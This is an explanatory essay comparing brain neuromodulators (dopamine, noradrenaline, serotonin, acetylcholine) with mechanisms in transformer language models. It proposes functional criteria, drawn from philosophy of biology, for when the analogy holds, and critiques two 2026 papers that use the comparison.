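# When Does a Language Model Mechanism Count as Neuromodulation?

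## What do neuromodulators do in a brain, and how does a language model produce text?

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond to their other inputs, or how the connections between neurons strengthen and weaken. The best known are dopamine, noradrenaline (norepinephrine in American texts), serotonin and acetylcholine. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People can change how the model behaves without changing its weights by making its choice of words more random, putting instructions ahead of the user's question, or adding a vector to its internal activity while it runs. Any of these can change the overall character of the output, somewhat as a change in arousal affects an animal's behaviour as a whole. Whether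 any of them counts as neuromodulation depends on what neuromodulators do in a brain and on what happens inside a model between one token and the next.

### Two kinds of signal between neurons

Fast communication in the brain passes from one cell to another across a synapse. A neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, the action potential, which travels down its axon. At the end of the axon, the pulse lets in calcium ions. The calcium binds to a protein, which causes small packets of transmitter to fuse with the cell membrane and empty into the narrow gap between the cells. The transmitter is usually glutamate, which excites the next cell, or GABA, which mostly inhibits it. It binds to receptors that are ion channels, which open and let ions through, changing the receiving cell's voltage. The exchange takes about a millisecond. Zhang, Monteggia and Kavalali (2025), in *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter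 release modes on neuronal signaling*, put it at less than a few milliseconds.

Most neuromodulator receptors work through G proteins rather than acting as ion channels. G proteins are molecules on the inner side of the membrane that start a chain of chemical reactions in the cell. Those reactions can move other receptors around and change which proteins the cell makes and which genes it expresses. Acetylcholine is a partial exception, since one of its two receptor families consists of ion channels. The effects of these reactions build up and fade over seconds to minutes, and sometimes longer. Many neuromodulator release sites are swellings along the axon with no partner cell directly opposite. The chemical diffuses from them over micrometres to millimetres and reaches receptors on many cells, which neuroscientists call volume transmission. According to Zhang and colleagues, neuromodulators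 "bias, gate, or tune" the processing of other inputs and do not usually carry precise moment-to-moment information, although dopamine also has fast, very local effects.

Guarino, Carannante and Destexhe (2025), in *A unified model library maps how neuromodulation reshapes the excitability landscape*, name four features that separate neuromodulators from ordinary transmitters. Specific groups of neurons produce them, and those neurons project diffusely. Neuromodulators also usually have longer-lasting effects, and they act by changing how a cell responds to other transmitters.

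The way neuromodulators alter a response is easiest to see in a single neuron. Guarino and colleagues gathered 30 voltage recordings, covering seven types of neuron from five regions of human and rodent nervous systems, some under control conditions and some under one of five neuromodulators. They fitted a simple mathematical model of a neuron to each condition, with one equation for the cell's voltage and one for a slower current that builds up as the cell fires. They found two kinds of change: "scaling", in which the neuron's firing pattern stayed the same but grew stronger or weaker, and "switching", in which the neuron changed to a different pattern. The team digitized the recordings from figures in published papers, often with only a few traces for a given cell type, so the claim that only these two effects exist is safest when limited to this sample.

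Neuromodulators also change the strength of particular synapses. In a 2017 experiment that Zhang and colleagues recount, Tang and Trussell studied a brainstem region where auditory fibres and fibres carrying signals from other senses converge on the same neurons. The neurons still received both inputs under serotonin, but it strengthened the multisensory input and weakened the auditory one.

Neuromodulators also affect plasticity, the lasting change in synaptic strength that underlies much of learning. In the prefrontal cortex, activating one type of serotonin receptor induces long-term depression, a persistent weakening of excitatory synapses. In the hippocampus, serotonin can shift the threshold for long-term potentiation, a persistent strengthening of synapses.

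A neuromodulator's effect depends as much on the receptor as on the chemical. Serotonin has at least 14 receptor subtypes. Dopamine has five, in two families that typically have opposite effects on the cell's internal chemistry. A statement such as "dopamine excites neurons" is therefore incomplete without specifying the neurons and their receptors.

### The four main systems

The neurons that make these chemicals are mostly in a few small clusters deep in the brain, and their axons reach much of the rest. Dopamine comes mainly from two midbrain regions, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area. Its best-supported role is in learning from reward. Dopamine neurons usually fire slowly, at 0.2 to 10 pulses a second, but they fire in faster, synchronized bursts when an unexpected reward arrives or when a cue predicts one. Addiction provides further evidence. The review *From lobotomy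 to connectomics* notes that virtually all addictive drugs raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a target of the ventral tegmental area.

Noradrenaline comes mainly from the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem, and promotes arousal. Activity there moves the cortex and thalamus away from the synchronized slow waves typical of deep sleep. Acetylcholine, from the basal forebrain and the upper brainstem, has a related effect on the cortex. According to *Rhythmic network activity in human brain slices*, adding acetylcholine to slices of human cortex desynchronized their spontaneous slow oscillations.

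Serotonin neurons lie mostly in the raphe nuclei of the brainstem and send axons throughout the brain and spinal cord. Serotonin helps regulate the sleep-wake cycle, appetite, anxiety and mood. Neuromodulators and functions do not match one to one. Anatomists group the neurons that release noradrenaline, serotonin, dopamine and histamine into a single ascending arousal network, which *High Resolution Postmortem MRI Discovers Developing Structural Connectivity* traces in human brains.

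### How a model turns context into one more token

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Given a context (the text so far) such as "The soup is still too", the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The steps below are the standard sequence described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

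The program first splits the text into tokens and looks each one up in a table, the embedding matrix, which holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "too" is the starting value of a vector at that position. As the calculation moves up through the layers, each layer takes this vector as input and adds something to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

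Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of the layer's two blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, but the stream itself does no processing. Whatever one layer adds remains available to later layers unless some layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of components in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

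Current models normalize the residual stream vector before each block. The original method, layer normalization, subtracts the mean of the components, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies learned scaling factors and offsets. Many newer models skip the subtraction and only rescale. Both methods give the block an input of standard size, so the block responds much more to the vector's direction than to its length.

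The attention block moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. The query at "too" represents what is relevant to that position, the keys act as labels on the positions it can draw on, and the values hold the information that will move. For a query $q_i$ at position $i$, the weight on position $j$ is

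$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head's output is the average of the values under these weights, $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$, which a further matrix converts into an addition to the residual stream. The sum stops at $i$ because no position may draw on tokens that come after it. In the example, some head might put most of its weight on "soup", and information about food would then enter the stream at "too".

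The feed-forward block comes next. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. Recent models include a third matrix that acts as a gate. The block applies the same weights to each position separately, so it doesn't mix information across tokens. Feed-forward blocks typically hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026).

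After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If "hot", "salty" and "cold" were the only candidates and had logits of 5, 4 and 2, their probabilities would be 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 percent. The sampler, a short piece of ordinary code, often divides the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax, then draws a token at random according to the resulting probabilities. The program appends this token to the context and repeats the procedure.

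### What carries over from one token to the next

Suppose the sampler picked "hot". The model now processes "hot" at a new position, where the residual stream starts from the embedding of "hot", not from the final vector at "too". Information from earlier positions reaches the new one only through attention, which needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens.

Those keys and values do not change when the text grows, because no position draws on later ones. The program can therefore compute them once and store them in the KV (key-value) cache. The cache leaves out old queries because they are not needed again. Tarasov and colleagues distinguish two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and fills the cache. In decoding, it takes one token at a time, computes a query, key and value for that token alone, and reads the earlier keys and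 values from the cache.

For a single text, the cache takes $2 \times L \times T \times H \times d_h \times b$ bytes, with $L$ layers, $T$ tokens, $H$ key-value heads of dimension $d_h$, and $b$ bytes per number. A model with 32 layers and 8 such heads of dimension 128, at two bytes per number, needs about 131 kilobytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for 10,000 tokens.

The cache saves time without changing the output, apart from small rounding differences. A program could delete it, run the model over the text again and get the same keys and values back. So in an ordinary model, as long as nobody interferes with its internal activity, whatever persists from one token to the next is either in the text or can be computed from the text and the weights. By contrast, nobody could work out the level of noradrenaline in an animal's cortex from a transcript of what the animal had seen and done, because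 that level also depends on how long ago the animal slept and on many other things the transcript doesn't include.

### When the weights change

The weights get their values in training. The training program compares the model's predicted probabilities with the actual next tokens in a long stretch of text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training use other objectives, such as scores for whole answers. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "train then deploy" paradigm.

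A model with fixed weights can still use new information. If a user explains the rules of an invented game, the explanation becomes part of the context, and the model can use it through attention to play the game. But the weights don't change, so once the explanation leaves the context, the model has no more information about the game than it had before.

A language model's weights normally stay fixed during use, but researchers have built models whose weights change. Feng and colleagues turned the last matrix of feed-forward blocks into "fast weights". The model processes a chunk of text with the matrix's current values, then updates the matrix with one step of gradient descent, so it processes the next chunk with slightly different weights. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best, and the method improved a four-billion-parameter model on tasks with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Other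 methods learn from reward. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes one called TTRL, in which the model samples answers to questions without an answer key and the training signal comes from those answers.

This line of work is growing quickly. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a model by Jiajun Fan and colleagues that repaired a deliberately broken version of itself by editing its own weights. These systems matter for any comparison that involves learning, because a model with fixed weights cannot learn anything lasting.

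### What the name would have to mean

If an engineer calls some quantity in a language model its dopamine, the name is not evidence that the quantity acts like dopamine in a brain. Someone who knows the word from biology will expect the quantity to affect motivation, so that a model with more of it persists longer at a hard task, and to affect how much the model learns from success. They may also expect something like a mood, which arises from causes inside the system and affects unrelated tasks for a while. Any of these could be true of a particular mechanism, but people who infer them from the name may make confident predictions that fail. Someone who rejects the comparison only because a language model contains no chemicals could also overlook a mechanism that does the same job by other means.

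Five criteria define a neuromodulator's job. The first three correspond to features on Guarino and colleagues' list. The other two come from how neurons that release neuromodulators change their firing with an animal's circumstances and how these chemicals affect plasticity.

1. Reach: one low-dimensional signal, which a few numbers can describe, affects many parts of the system.
2. Duration: the signal outlasts the individual computations it affects.
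3. Modulation: the signal changes how the system processes its inputs and does not itself supply the content of the output.
4. State dependence: the system sets the signal's level from its own condition or recent history.
5. Influence on learning: the signal changes what, or how much, the system learns from an experience.

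## What makes the comparison more than a metaphor?

No mechanism in a language model is chemically like noradrenaline, so the comparison has to rest on function. Philosophers of biology use "function" in two main senses, and the same part of a model can have a neuromodulatory function in one sense but not the other.

### A part's job and a part's history

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) defined a part's function as what it contributes to something the larger system can do. The heart functions as a pump because its pumping helps explain how the circulatory system moves oxygen, food and waste. More exactly, a part $x$ functions as a pump in a system $s$, relative to an analysis of what $s$ can do, if $x$ can pump in $s$ and the analysis correctly explains the system's ability partly by citing that pumping. Philosophers call this a causal-role function, and it doesn't depend on how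 the part got there.

The definition seems too broad, because the heart also makes a noise, and someone could cite the heart to explain the noise of the circulatory system. Cummins replied that there is little point in such an explanation when the part does much the same thing as the whole. An analysis explains more when the parts are simpler than the whole, do a different kind of thing, and produce what the whole does through a complicated organization. He accepted that this makes function a matter of degree. If an engineer explains a chatbot's ability to give longer or shorter answers by pointing to a length setting, calling that setting a regulator adds almost nothing.

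Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defined function by history instead. On her account, the heart's function is to pump because earlier hearts pumped, and their pumping helped spread the genes for hearts. This is called a selected-effect function, or in her term a proper function. She accepted the strange consequence that if scattered molecules happened to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump without having pumping as its function, because it would have no history. But her account allows a part to fail at its function. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its function, whereas on Cummins's definition a part has only the functions it is able to perform.

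Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's residual stream whose strength rises after the model fails at a coding task. When they suppress it, the model stops double-checking its work. By Cummins's definition, the direction functions as a regulator of caution because it helps explain how the model adjusts to failure. Its proper function depends on why training produced it, and so could differ between two models with identical weights. The direction may have formed because human authors write more tentatively after a mistake, and it helped the model predict their next words. In that case its proper function is to predict tentative prose, and its effect on the model's own coding is a by-product. If a later round of training strengthened the direction because careful second attempts scored higher, regulating caution would also be a proper function.

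Even philosophers who define function by history would not all treat the example alike. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defined a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Her fuller wording, which Buller quotes, mentions genotypes and ancestors' reproductive success, so taken literally it gives no function to any part of a language model. Millikan's broader definition covers tools, words and learned behaviour. It also includes "derived" functions, which a thing inherits from the purpose of whatever produced it. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that these can cover traits that first appear within an individual's lifetime. A model's training is closer to change within a lifetime than to evolution.

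The causal-role sense of "function" is more practical for deciding whether a mechanism counts as neuromodulation, because researchers can change a part and measure what happens, while the reasons training produced it may be impossible to recover. All five criteria describe causal roles. However, Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that explanations of how bodies and brains operate rely partly on a notion of normal function, which Cummins's original definition does not supply. According to *Functions and Populations*, only the "proper" sense of the word separates functions from side effects and malfunctions. Someone who relies on causal roles alone can therefore report that a mechanism modulates a model, but not that it is malfunctioning.

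### What an analogy has to carry over

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse divided any analogy into three parts, using the comparison of gas molecules to billiard balls as her example. The positive analogy consists of the properties they share, such as moving and colliding. The negative analogy consists of the properties they don't share, such as the colour of billiard balls. The neutral analogy consists of the properties nobody has checked yet. Hesse thought this third part makes an analogy useful in science, because it suggests what to test next.

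The negative analogy between neuromodulators and language models is that the models lack the chemistry. A strong candidate would share some known features with a neuromodulator and leave others open to experiment. For example, researchers could test whether a proposed counterpart in a model, applied at the same strength, has opposite effects on different inputs, as serotonin did in Tang and Trussell's experiment. If nobody can name such an experiment, the comparison is only a metaphor.

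The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that analogies rest on shared relations more than on shared surface features. People who compare an atom to the solar system mean that in both, a small body circles a heavier one that attracts it, not that the nucleus is hot and yellow. For Gentner, the best analogies share a connected system of relations, especially causal ones, where each relation helps explain the next. Neuromodulation has such a system, in which an animal's circumstances trigger the release of a chemical, which alters responses in many circuits and so changes behaviour and learning. A setting that makes a model's output livelier shares one surface feature with arousal, but it would need several of those links, in the same order, to share the structure.

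*Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), by the artificial intelligence researcher Drew McDermott, criticized programmers for naming parts of a program after the mental abilities they hoped to produce. A programmer who calls a procedure "UNDERSTAND" can easily believe that it understands. McDermott suggested renaming it something like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it did. He thought the General Problem Solver, an early AI program, should have had a duller name that described how it searched. The same renaming test works equally well on a variable called "dopamine".

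### Neuroscientists disagree about the word too

McDermott's test assumes that the biological word has a clear meaning, and "neuromodulator" has never quite had one. According to Werner and Mitterauer (2013), in *Neuromodulatory systems*, the idea arose from a mixed set of observations that did not fit the standard picture of a transmitter acting locally at a synapse. Ernst Florey already had "neurotransmitters and modulators" in the title of a 1967 paper, but when R. Key Dismukes reviewed the field in *New concepts of molecular communication among neurons* (1979), he found no consensus on what defines modulation. *No real alternative to existing definitions of neuronal communication* (Coscina, 1979), one of the replies printed alongside his article, defended the existing terms.

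In *Peptide Neuroregulators*, Jack Barchas, Evans and colleagues (1985) tried to clarify the vocabulary by using "neuroregulator" as the general term. In their scheme, neurotransmitters relay an electrical signal across a synapse to a neighbouring cell, and neuromodulators affect transmission in other ways. They divided neuromodulators into synaptic ones, which alter how a transmitter behaves within a synapse, and hormonal ones, which can act at a distance and in several places. They also required a neuromodulator to alter nerve cells' activity specifically, which rules out anything that only speeds up or slows down the cells' metabolism. Barchas and colleagues still complained that the nomenclature was holding the field back and that it had no "table of elements".

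Later authors have not settled the question. Werner and Mitterauer proposed using "neuromodulation" for the whole set of processes that affect synaptic transmission, which is far broader than usual. Lockhofen and Mulert (2021), in *Neurochemistry of Visual Attention*, write that there is "no exact definition" of a neuromodulator, so they define neuromodulation by exclusion, as any transmission that does not directly excite or inhibit the receiving cell.

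Acetylcholine shows why a list of chemicals cannot replace a definition. Barchas and colleagues cited it as a prime example of a neurotransmitter. Lockhofen and Mulert agree that it is an important transmitter where nerves meet muscles, but describe its actions in the brain as mainly neuromodulatory. The criteria must therefore apply to what a signal does in a particular place. The same is true of a language model, where one kind of component might modulate in one layer and do something else in another.

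Millikan thought the search for necessary and sufficient conditions behind everyday words was confused, though Neander defended it. Millikan argued that a scientific definition describes the phenomenon behind a word, as when chemists define water by its molecule. Sometimes a word covers two phenomena, as "jade" covers two different minerals. "Neuromodulator" may well be such a word. The five criteria describe only one of the things it covers, the widespread and slow regulation for which noradrenaline is a model case. The synaptic neuromodulators that Barchas and colleagues describe would often fail the criterion of reach.

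### Fixing the system first

Cummins's definition always refers to a containing system. Ernest Nagel's older account of functions was similar in that a component has its function relative to a goal state of the larger system, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* explains. Anyone who tests a model has to decide first what that larger system is, because the answer can change the result.

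The choice of system changes the result even for noradrenaline. If the system is the cortex alone, noradrenaline does not meet the state-dependence criterion, because it arrives from the brainstem at a level that the cortex may influence but does not set. If the system is the whole brain, it meets the criterion. In neuroscience, Werner and Mitterauer make a related distinction between intrinsic modulation, where neurons inside a circuit release the modulator, and extrinsic modulation, where the modulator comes from processes outside the circuit. Extrinsic modulation usually takes up to several seconds and can organize whole groups of circuits at once.

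For a language model, the boundary can enclose the network alone, the network with its sampler, the whole application, or the training process. An application might count a model's failed attempts and, after the third, strengthen a signal inside the network. The application meets the fourth criterion because it regulates that signal based on its own recent history. If the boundary encloses only the network, outside code imposes the signal, much as a doctor sets the dose of a drug.

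Neither answer is wrong, but a tester has to choose one boundary and apply all five criteria within it. Otherwise someone could find reach in the network, state dependence in the application and influence on learning in the training process, and label the combination a neuromodulator even though the parts never work together. A very wide boundary also makes the test too easy to pass. If the system includes the user, even a dial that the user turns by hand after a bad answer counts as responding to the system's own state.

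### How many criteria are enough?

A tester also needs a rule for turning five results into a verdict. At a minimum, noradrenaline should pass and fast transmission by glutamate should fail. A remembered location is a harder case. After an animal sees a flash of light, some of its neurons may keep firing for several seconds in a pattern that represents where the flash was. Many regions use that information, and two numbers are enough to describe it.

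| Criterion | Noradrenaline | Fast glutamate transmission | Remembered location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duration | Yes | No | Yes |
| Modulation | Yes | No | No |
| State dependence | Yes | Loosely | Yes |
| Influence on learning | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

Glutamate meets some of the criteria for neuromodulation. Neurons release it in response to activity elsewhere in the brain, which is a loose kind of state dependence, and NMDA receptors, a type of glutamate receptor, help strengthen synapses. Glutamate fails on reach because, although it is found throughout the brain, each synapse carries its own signal.

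The strictest rule requires all five criteria. It classifies noradrenaline and glutamate correctly, but it excludes too much. If a drug blocked all lasting change in an animal's synapses, noradrenaline would still wake the animal and alter its responses to sights and sounds, yet it would no longer count as a neuromodulator under this rule. If "learning" means lasting change, the rule would also reject every mechanism in a model with fixed weights before anyone ran an experiment.

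A cluster rule is more lenient. It weights the criteria equally and requires only a minimum number of them. A minimum of two admits glutamate. A minimum of three excludes glutamate and easily admits noradrenaline, but it also admits the remembered location, which is content rather than a change in how the brain handles content. Everything in a language model's context is stored content that can affect the rest of the text, so an equal-weight rule would probably count ordinary memory as neuromodulation.

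The remaining option is to require some criteria and grade mechanisms on the rest. The natural ones to require are reach, duration and modulation, the three that match Guarino and colleagues' list. Noradrenaline meets all three and does well on the other two. Glutamate meets none of the three, and the remembered location fails on modulation.

The rule also handles drugs sensibly. Dexmedetomidine, a sedative that acts on noradrenaline receptors, passes the core of the rule but scores zero on state dependence, because an anaesthetist sets the dose. The drug modulates the patient's brain without being regulated by it, and a pass-or-fail verdict would record only one of these facts. Grading also suits Cummins's view that functions come in degrees.

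Of the three, the core-and-grades rule handles these cases best, but researchers can reasonably disagree about which criteria belong in the core. One who cares mainly about how animals learn, for example, could make influence on learning compulsory. Testers should therefore always report their verdict with the criteria the mechanism met and the boundary they used.

### Two attempts from 2026

Li, Milling and colleagues (2026), in *Neurotransmitters as a Missing Dimension in Artificial Neural Networks*, do put learning at the centre. Their position paper proposes neuromodulation as a "third axis of learning", alongside neural activity and changes in connection strength. Ordinary training, they argue, applies the same update rule to every weight, whatever the network's condition. They want signals that depend on the network's internal state to control where, when and how much it learns. One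 of their equations adds such a signal to the standard training step:

$$w^{t+1} = w^t - \sigma f_l(s^t)\,\nabla_w L$$

Here $w^t$ is a weight at training step $t$, $\sigma$ is the learning rate, and $\nabla_w L$ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error $L$ grows fastest. The new part is $f_l(s^t)$, a multiplier that depends on the network's state $s^t$. A multiplier of 0.5 makes the network learn half as much from the same error.

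This is a real proposal about structure, and it passes McDermott's test because nothing is lost by calling $f_l$ a "state-dependent learning-rate multiplier". Li and colleagues acknowledge that common training methods such as Adam already adapt the size of each update. They say the difference is that those methods respond mainly to optimization statistics rather than to the network's wider internal state or its surroundings. Whether this difference helps is unknown, since the paper contains no experiments and presents its framework as a conceptual draft.

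The biological names carry less weight elsewhere in the paper. A companion equation is supposed to let some weights stay stable while others change freely:

$$w^{t+1} = f_w(s^t)\,(w^t - \sigma \nabla_w L)$$

The multiplier now applies to the whole weight, not only to the update. When the multiplier is 1, the weight takes its ordinary training step, and when it is 0.9, the weight also shrinks by a tenth at every step. No constant multiplier keeps an existing weight from changing, so the equation describes controlled forgetting better than protection.

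The paper's long table of chemicals and their artificial counterparts has a similar problem. It includes dopamine and serotonin, but also GABA, the energy-carrying molecule ATP, and glutamate, which any useful rule has to exclude. The table gives glutamate's counterpart as "standard excitatory weights", so by that standard every neural network already has a neurotransmitter system. Li and colleagues also write that neurotransmitters carry no explicit information, but their table lists glutamate as driving most of the brain's forward and feedback signals.

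Other rows in the table do better. The suggested counterpart of nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through tissue, is a field that spreads through a network and adjusts learning rates locally. The table cites a 2017 paper by Roby Velez and Jeff Clune, who used diffusing signals to keep simple networks from losing old skills as they learned new ones. The biology suggested that nearby connections should share a learning signal, and the researchers could test that idea.

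Software can also use the names of neuromodulators without reproducing any of their effects. *ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) describes a memory system for agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and need to keep facts between sessions. One component, the NeuromodulatorEngine, has four channels named after dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine. Each channel rests at 0.5, jumps when certain events occur, and returns to rest with a half-life of five minutes. The dopamine and serotonin channels oppose each other with a coefficient of −0.3. The engine converts the four levels into settings for exploration, learning rate, patience in consolidating memories, and attention to new information.

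As designed, the engine has several of the right relations: a few numbers, slow decay, and levels that depend on recent events. In the working system, however, no other part of the program uses the four settings. The corrected version of the paper, from October 2026, states this and calls the brain-derived names "inspirational anchors". By Millikan's standard, the engine may still have the function of modulating memory, just as a defective can opener still has the function of opening cans. By Cummins's standard, it has no such function, because the settings contribute nothing to what the system can do. It fails on reach and modulation for the same reason. Yet the paper's comparison table still lists "neuromodulation" as a feature of ZenBrain and marks it absent from all eight rival systems.

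Bering also ran simulations to test the effect of removing the NeuromodulatorEngine. Without it, a quality score that combined how many facts survived with how accurately the system retrieved them fell by 0.1 percent under mild conditions and by 83 percent under the harshest ones. But the simulations used a stand-in for the engine that, among other things, multiplied a fact's starting strength by a partly random factor and slowed its decay by a quarter when a value called arousal was above 0.6. Another component in the same test was named after the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Its stand-in multiplied the rate of forgetting by 0.7 whatever the state of the system. Removing that constant cut quality by 92.6 percent, more than removing the supposed neuromodulators did.

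## How widely must the signal spread, and how long must it last?

A mechanism must pass on both reach and duration to satisfy the core-and-grades rule, regardless of the other criteria, so a tester needs a threshold for each. The traditional guide is the broadcast view of neuromodulation, in which a few cells send the same long-lasting signal to the whole brain. Recent measurements support part of this view and contradict the rest, and thresholds based on all of it would probably exclude dopamine and possibly noradrenaline.

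### A few thousand cells with very long axons

The anatomy of the locus coeruleus is the best argument that a neuromodulatory signal must spread widely. Breton-Provencher, Drummond and Sur (2021), in *Locus Coeruleus Norepinephrine in Learned Behavior*, give its size as about 3,000 neurons in rodents and 50,000 in humans. Su, Kosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, mapped it in eight mice and counted about 1,500 noradrenaline neurons in 0.13 cubic millimetres. That matches the earlier rodent figure if the count covers one side of the brain. They found dense axons from these neurons in every part of the brain and spinal cord except the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain that receives much of the brain's dopamine.

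The team also traced 132 of the neurons in full. Their axons averaged 34 centimetres in total length, and the largest cell had 70 centimetres, apparently a record for a mouse neuron. No single cell supplied the whole brain, and most had one main territory. Cells near the top of the nucleus mainly sent their axons forward to the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory bulb, while cells near the bottom mainly supplied the brainstem and spinal cord. Gene activity also changed gradually from top to bottom, with no sharp boundary between cell types. Noradrenaline's wide reach therefore comes from the population as a whole, and anatomy alone can't show whether all the cells send the same signal.

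### Does every target get the same signal?

Su and colleagues recorded from these neurons while mice chose between two water spouts. The chance of a reward at each spout changed from time to time, so the mice had to keep learning. Each trial began with a cue, and 240 of 241 cells fired faster in the 300 milliseconds after it, which looks very much like a broadcast.

The cells differed in their activity around this shared response. Those near the top of the nucleus tended to fire more on trials when the mouse switched spouts, while those near the bottom tended to be more active just before cues that the mouse ignored. When the outcome arrived, some cells responded to reward prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, which many neuroscientists regard as a teaching signal. Others fired when no reward came, whatever the mouse had expected. The noradrenaline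 axons in the frontal cortex mostly followed the prediction error.

These tendencies are fairly loose. A cell's position accounted for about 15 percent of the variation between cells in the effect linked to ignored cues, and 17 percent in the effect linked to switching. A cell's nearest neighbours predicted its preference for switching no better than chance. The recordings suggest a largely shared signal with a few variations.

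Artificial stimulation of the nucleus suggests a more limited reach. Anumba, Kelberman and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of locus coeruleus optogenetic stimulation on global spatiotemporal patterns*, used light to drive the locus coeruleus in rats at rates that imitate its natural firing, and scanned the whole brain with functional MRI. The changes were small and confined to particular regions. However, the rats were under anaesthesia, no condition had more than seven stimulated animals, and the light reached the nucleus on only one side of the brain. And because functional MRI measures blood oxygen, it could easily miss a widespread change in how neurons respond to their inputs.

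Dopamine varies more from place to place. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, measured it simultaneously at two sites in the striatum, one in the prefrontal cortex and one in the amygdala in seven mice. The mice had learned that a tone predicted a drop of water. The researchers then sometimes gave water without the tone, withheld it after the tone, or delivered a puff of air, either alone or in place of the expected water. When the expected water did not arrive, dopamine fell at both striatal sites, as the prediction-error account requires, but rose in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala. The air puff raised dopamine at all four sites, although it made the mice less eager for water afterwards.

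Bouchard and colleagues modelled the response $D_r$ in each region $r$ as a mixture of two ingredients:

$$D_r = \beta_{R,r}\,R + \beta_{S,r}\,S$$

Here $R$ is the reward prediction error and $S$ is the physical intensity of the stimulus. For each event, $R$ and $S$ are the same in all four regions, and only the weights $\beta_{R,r}$ and $\beta_{S,r}$ differ. Prediction error had more weight at the striatal sites, and intensity had more weight in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala. If this is right, the dopamine signal isn't uniform, but it is still low-dimensional, because two numbers describe each event for all the targets. However, the experiment doesn't prove that the regions share these two components, because the model assumes they do. The researchers also had to assume that a puff of air is a stronger stimulus than a drop of water.

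Even within the striatum, dopamine does not rise everywhere at once. *Acetylcholine waves and dopamine release in the striatum* (Matityahu, Gilin and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier imaging that showed dopamine crossing the striatum in waves. The waves travelled outward from the midline side when a mouse had to act to earn a reward, and inward when the reward followed a cue regardless of what the mouse did. The paper also reports similar waves of acetylcholine. In one group of three mice, these lasted about 0.4 seconds and came roughly every 5 seconds. In a second group, imaged with a different sensor, they lasted about 0.5 seconds and came every 9 seconds.

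The striatum itself may help create these waves. Neurons within it release acetylcholine, which can make nearby dopamine axons fire without any pulse from the midbrain. In slices of striatum, dopamine release spread from an electrode on a scale of about 500 micrometres, and a drug that blocks the relevant acetylcholine receptors halved that distance. The dopamine cells in the midbrain therefore do not fully determine how much dopamine each target gets.

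### Precise delivery and diffuse delivery

Neuroscientists also disagree about how far dopamine travels after an axon releases it. Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser (2024) reviewed the evidence in *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* and concluded that dopamine signalling does not rely on synapses. Only about a quarter of the swellings on a dopamine axon contain the proteins needed for rapid release, and one electron microscope study found that only about 1 percent form synaptic contacts.

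In *Synapse-like specializations at dopamine release sites orchestrate efficient and precise neuromodulatory signaling*, Bulumulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They grew dopamine neurons on a film that lights up when dopamine touches it, and saw release from about a third of the swellings in a typical field of view. The active swellings were those in contact with another neuron's dendrites or cell body. Neurons in a dish form synapses very readily, so the team also looked at brain tissue from mice whose dopamine receptors carried a small tag. The receptors formed clusters that were closer to dopamine axons than expected by chance.

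This second result is stronger in some brain regions than in others. To estimate how many contacts would occur by chance, the researchers randomly shifted the images of the receptor clusters and counted again. For D1 receptors, the count fell to about half the real figure in the amygdala and cortex, but only to 83 percent of it in the striatum, where receptors are so dense that many contacts would occur by chance. About four-fifths of the receptor clusters in the striatum were not next to a swelling on a dopamine axon. Part of the dispute also seems to be about what counts as a synapse, because many of the contacts that Bulumulla and colleagues describe lack the usual synaptic structure.

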